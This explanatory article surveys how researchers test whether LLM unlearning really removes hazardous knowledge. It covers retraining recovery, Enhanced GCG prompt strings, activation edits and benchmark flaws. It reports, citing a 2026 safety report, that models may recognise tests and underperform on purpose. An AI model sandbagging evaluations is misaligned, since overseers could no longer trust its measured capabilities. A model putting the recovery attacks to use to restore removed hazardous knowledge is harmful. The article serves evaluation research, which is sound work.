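Deeb and Roger first reported that the attack also recovered randomly generated birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. When a reviewer asked about duplicate names, they found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing gives at least 25%, so those two methods seem to have removed most of the information.

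The correction affects how to interpret TOFU and similar benchmarks, which also rely on facts added by fine-tuning. If such facts are easier to remove, success on these benchmarks may not carry over to hazardous facts from the main training data. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, random birthdays, and the randomness could also have made them easier to remove. But the years of historical events are nearly as unrelated to one another, and those were recovered.

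### Why the test suits facts better than skills

The test works only if retraining on T can't teach the model what is in V, and skills don't meet this condition. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn addition, retrains it on 628 sums, and finds that it can do 157 others. The skill may have been hidden all along, or the model may have learned to add from the 628 sums. To find out, the developer would have to train a model that had never learned addition on the same 628 sums, but the test was meant to avoid the need for such a comparison model.

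Deeb and Roger acknowledge this problem and give coding as an example of a capability their test doesn't cover. They had to remove WMDP questions that test skills, such as predicting what a piece of code will output. They also removed questions that seemed to rely on the same information, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions.

The test also covers only the kinds of fact that somebody thought to collect. If the developer's list leaves out toxins, neither T nor V contains facts about them, so a recovery rate near chance is no evidence that the model has forgotten those facts.

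### When a test teaches the answers

Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly removed knowledge by using jailbreaks, changing activations and training the model further. But Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests themselves put the knowledge into the model.

Feng and colleagues' first example uses Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have known about TOFU's invented authors. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about these authors and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. It then did significantly better on questions it hadn't trained on. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model choose the right option, so a rise in accuracy after retraining doesn't always mean that old knowledge has returned.

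Deeb and Roger made a similar check on their dataset of birthdays. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on T, so retraining on T does little to help a model guess the other birthdays. They couldn't easily do the same for historical events, because any ordinary language model has learned about many of them.

Prompts can carry information too. In an attack called Enhanced GCG, a program searches for a string of about 100 tokens that gets an unlearned model to answer when placed before a question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold about

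100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The attack had achieved nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP's biology test, which has almost 1,300 questions. Each right answer is a choice among four options, or 2 bits, so the right answers amount to about

1,300 × 0.55 × 2 ≈ 1,430 bits

The string is therefore long enough to contain the answers, but it may not contain them. The program that searches for the string uses fewer than ten questions, so it would have to get the other answers from a model. To show that a string can add knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the biology test itself and used seven questions to find a string that worked on that copy. Putting this string before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the string carried some answers from the copy to the original or made the original better at using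 what it already knew.

Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. Measuring that information is hard, and they describe their own measures as rough.

### Right letters and wrong explanations

The format of the answer can greatly change the result. Researchers often score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model considers most probable. When Feng and colleagues scored the Enhanced GCG attack this way, accuracy on the biology test was 53.9%, but it was only 26.3% when the model wrote out its answers. The format also mattered after retraining, especially for models that had undergone NPO. Accuracy returned to its original level when they compared the probabilities of the letters, but not of the answers' full text.

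Feng and colleagues also measured how short a prompt can be and still produce the right answer, since a very short prompt has little room to supply the answer. When the model had to write the answer in full, RMU reduced the share of questions for which a short enough prompt existed, while NPO increased it above the original model's share. When the model only had to choose a letter, both methods reduced the share slightly. Which unlearning method appears to work can thus depend on the format. They recommend testing every model in several formats and publishing all the results.

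If a model can pick the right year for dozens of unrelated events on a multiple-choice test, some of that information must still be in its weights, even if the model can't put it into a sentence. Written answers are better evidence of whether somebody could use the information. But multiple-choice answers are weak evidence that the information is either present or usable when the test has patterns to exploit, as WMDP's original biology questions do, so a rise to 54% in multiple-choice accuracy could come partly from test-taking tricks.

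A researcher examined this problem in 2026 with six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training an RMU version on grade-school math raised its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 28% to 70%, close to the original 73%. Math problems don't teach biology, so most of this knowledge must have survived unlearning. In another experiment, the researcher recovered answers from two versions by removing one direction from their activations, then read what the models wrote for the questions they newly got right. Only 40% to 47% of these answers looked genuine, meaning that the explanation supported the chosen answer. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer or gave it no support.

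Some of the poor explanations probably accompany real knowledge, because unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain themselves. Even for questions that the same models had answered correctly both before and after the change, only 60% to 63% of the explanations looked genuine. The earlier figures therefore don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false. The samples were also small.

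Tests can also be wrong in the opposite direction, showing forgetting that hasn't happened. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example from TOFU, a question about what language an invented author usually writes in. After gradient ascent, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a score for shared wording fell from 1.00 to 0.20. The response still contained "English", the fact to be forgotten. The scores fell because the rest of the response had broken down.

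Thaker and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that unlearning benchmarks were weak measures of progress. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of that work, unlearning methods tended to fit the particular forget and retain sets they were given, and ordinary changes to the questions altered the results a lot, even when nobody was attacking the model.

### What a test for a skill would need

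Suppose a company used worked examples of memory errors in the programming language C as a forget set, and wants to know whether its model can still find flaws in software. It needs to test the model on other kinds of task, such as checking whether a website lets one customer open another's invoices, or spotting the weakness in a written design before anyone has programmed it. A new set of C programs with memory errors would be a poor test on its own. Yoon and colleagues likewise want tests on problems unlike those in the forgotten dataset. It would help if the task writers had never read the forget set, because they would be less likely to repeat its omissions.

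Even a perfect score for forgetting is evidence only about the collection of tasks that the test draws from. If a model could do 1% of the tasks in a collection, it would have only about a 5% chance of failing 300 drawn at random, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Failing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the model can do less than 1% of the tasks in that collection. But nobody can draw tasks at random from everything that counts as finding software flaws, so the model may still be able to do kinds of tasks that the collection leaves out.

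A reference model would help to distinguish a hidden skill from a newly learned one. The company could train two smaller models, one with the relevant data and a reference model without it, and apply its unlearning method to the first. It would then briefly train both models to find flaws, using the same examples. If the unlearned model then solved 40% of the held-out tasks and the reference model solved 10%, the unlearned model probably still had much of the skill. If both solved about 10%, this training would have revealed no hidden skill, though different training might. The results may also not hold for the full-sized model.

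The remaining requirement is to try to get the model to use the skill without relying on a fixed list of prompts. Shah and colleagues call this *elicitation*, and their methods include further training, better prompts and more computing time. They cite a case in which tools, written reasoning and other improvements raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A tester who had used only the plain model would have badly underestimated its ability. They also suggest giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Testers should be separate from the people who built the safeguards, they suggest, so that the two groups don't overlook the same things.

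Their plan describes several kinds of test for dangerous capabilities. Each can miss something different:

| Kind of test | What researchers measure | What a low score could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Whether the model picks the right answer | Knowledge that the model shows only in other formats |
| Open-ended questions | How good its written answers are | Skills that need tools or many steps |
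| Tasks for an AI agent | Whether it can do the work itself | Kinds of work that nobody included |
| Trials with people | Whether they do better with its help | Users with more skill or patience than the participants |

Some tests would be unethical to run. Researchers can't ask an amateur to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they have to test separate steps or related knowledge. Elicitation also has no obvious stopping point, because someone can always try another method. Shah and colleagues consider it an open question how much effort is enough. A company could reasonably aim to match the effort of a likely attacker, but it would have to guess what that attacker would do.

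The tests should also cover the model as people will use it. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that companies often compress large models before deployment, so testing only the uncompressed version may not be enough. It also reports that unlearning in one language can strengthen harmful content in another, which an English-only test would miss.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a low score could also mean that the model still has the capability but is underperforming on the test. Retraining it on some of the tasks may help, because this rewards the model for answering. But if the capability is a skill, retraining again risks teaching the model what it is supposed to have forgotten.

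### Two international assessments

The *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. In it, Bengio and colleagues write that unlearning can make models substantially safer, with the loss of some beneficial uses, but that it has been hard to remove knowledge thoroughly enough for open models to resist harmful retraining. They add that safeguards are still hard to test reliably, so nobody can be sure how well they would withstand real attacks.

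The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed in July, with contributors from companies, governments, universities and other organizations. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the same verdict, that unlearning can make models safer but making it robust has been a persistent challenge. They describe careful selection of the training data as the state of the art for open models. They cite evidence that the best unlearning methods designed to resist retraining withstood only several hundred training steps. They ask for methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge, and for tests to confirm that people can't easily train it back in.

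These documents share some writers, which weakens their agreement as evidence. Yoshua Bengio helped lead both. Stephen Casper, who proposed scoping models to their intended use, contributed to the first and was a lead writer of the second.

Their conclusion about robustness is still well supported. Deeb and Roger recovered most of the facts from the main training data with every method they tried, and Pal and colleagues brought back hazardous knowledge with unrelated examples. Feng and colleagues' objections reduce confidence in some of the recovery figures, but they don't explain why training on math restored knowledge of biology almost to its original level.

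The claim that unlearning makes models safer has narrower support. It is reasonable when a company runs the model itself and an ordinary user asks about a subject that the forget set covers well. Even then, much of the evidence consists of multiple-choice scores, and Casper and colleagues point out that researchers haven't yet thoroughly compared the methods meant to resist retraining. Both assessments use biological threats and realistic nude images as examples, which people can recognize when they see them. A skill such as persuasion has no agreed set of tasks and no reference model that lacks the skill, so the favorable part of the rating can't yet be extended to it.
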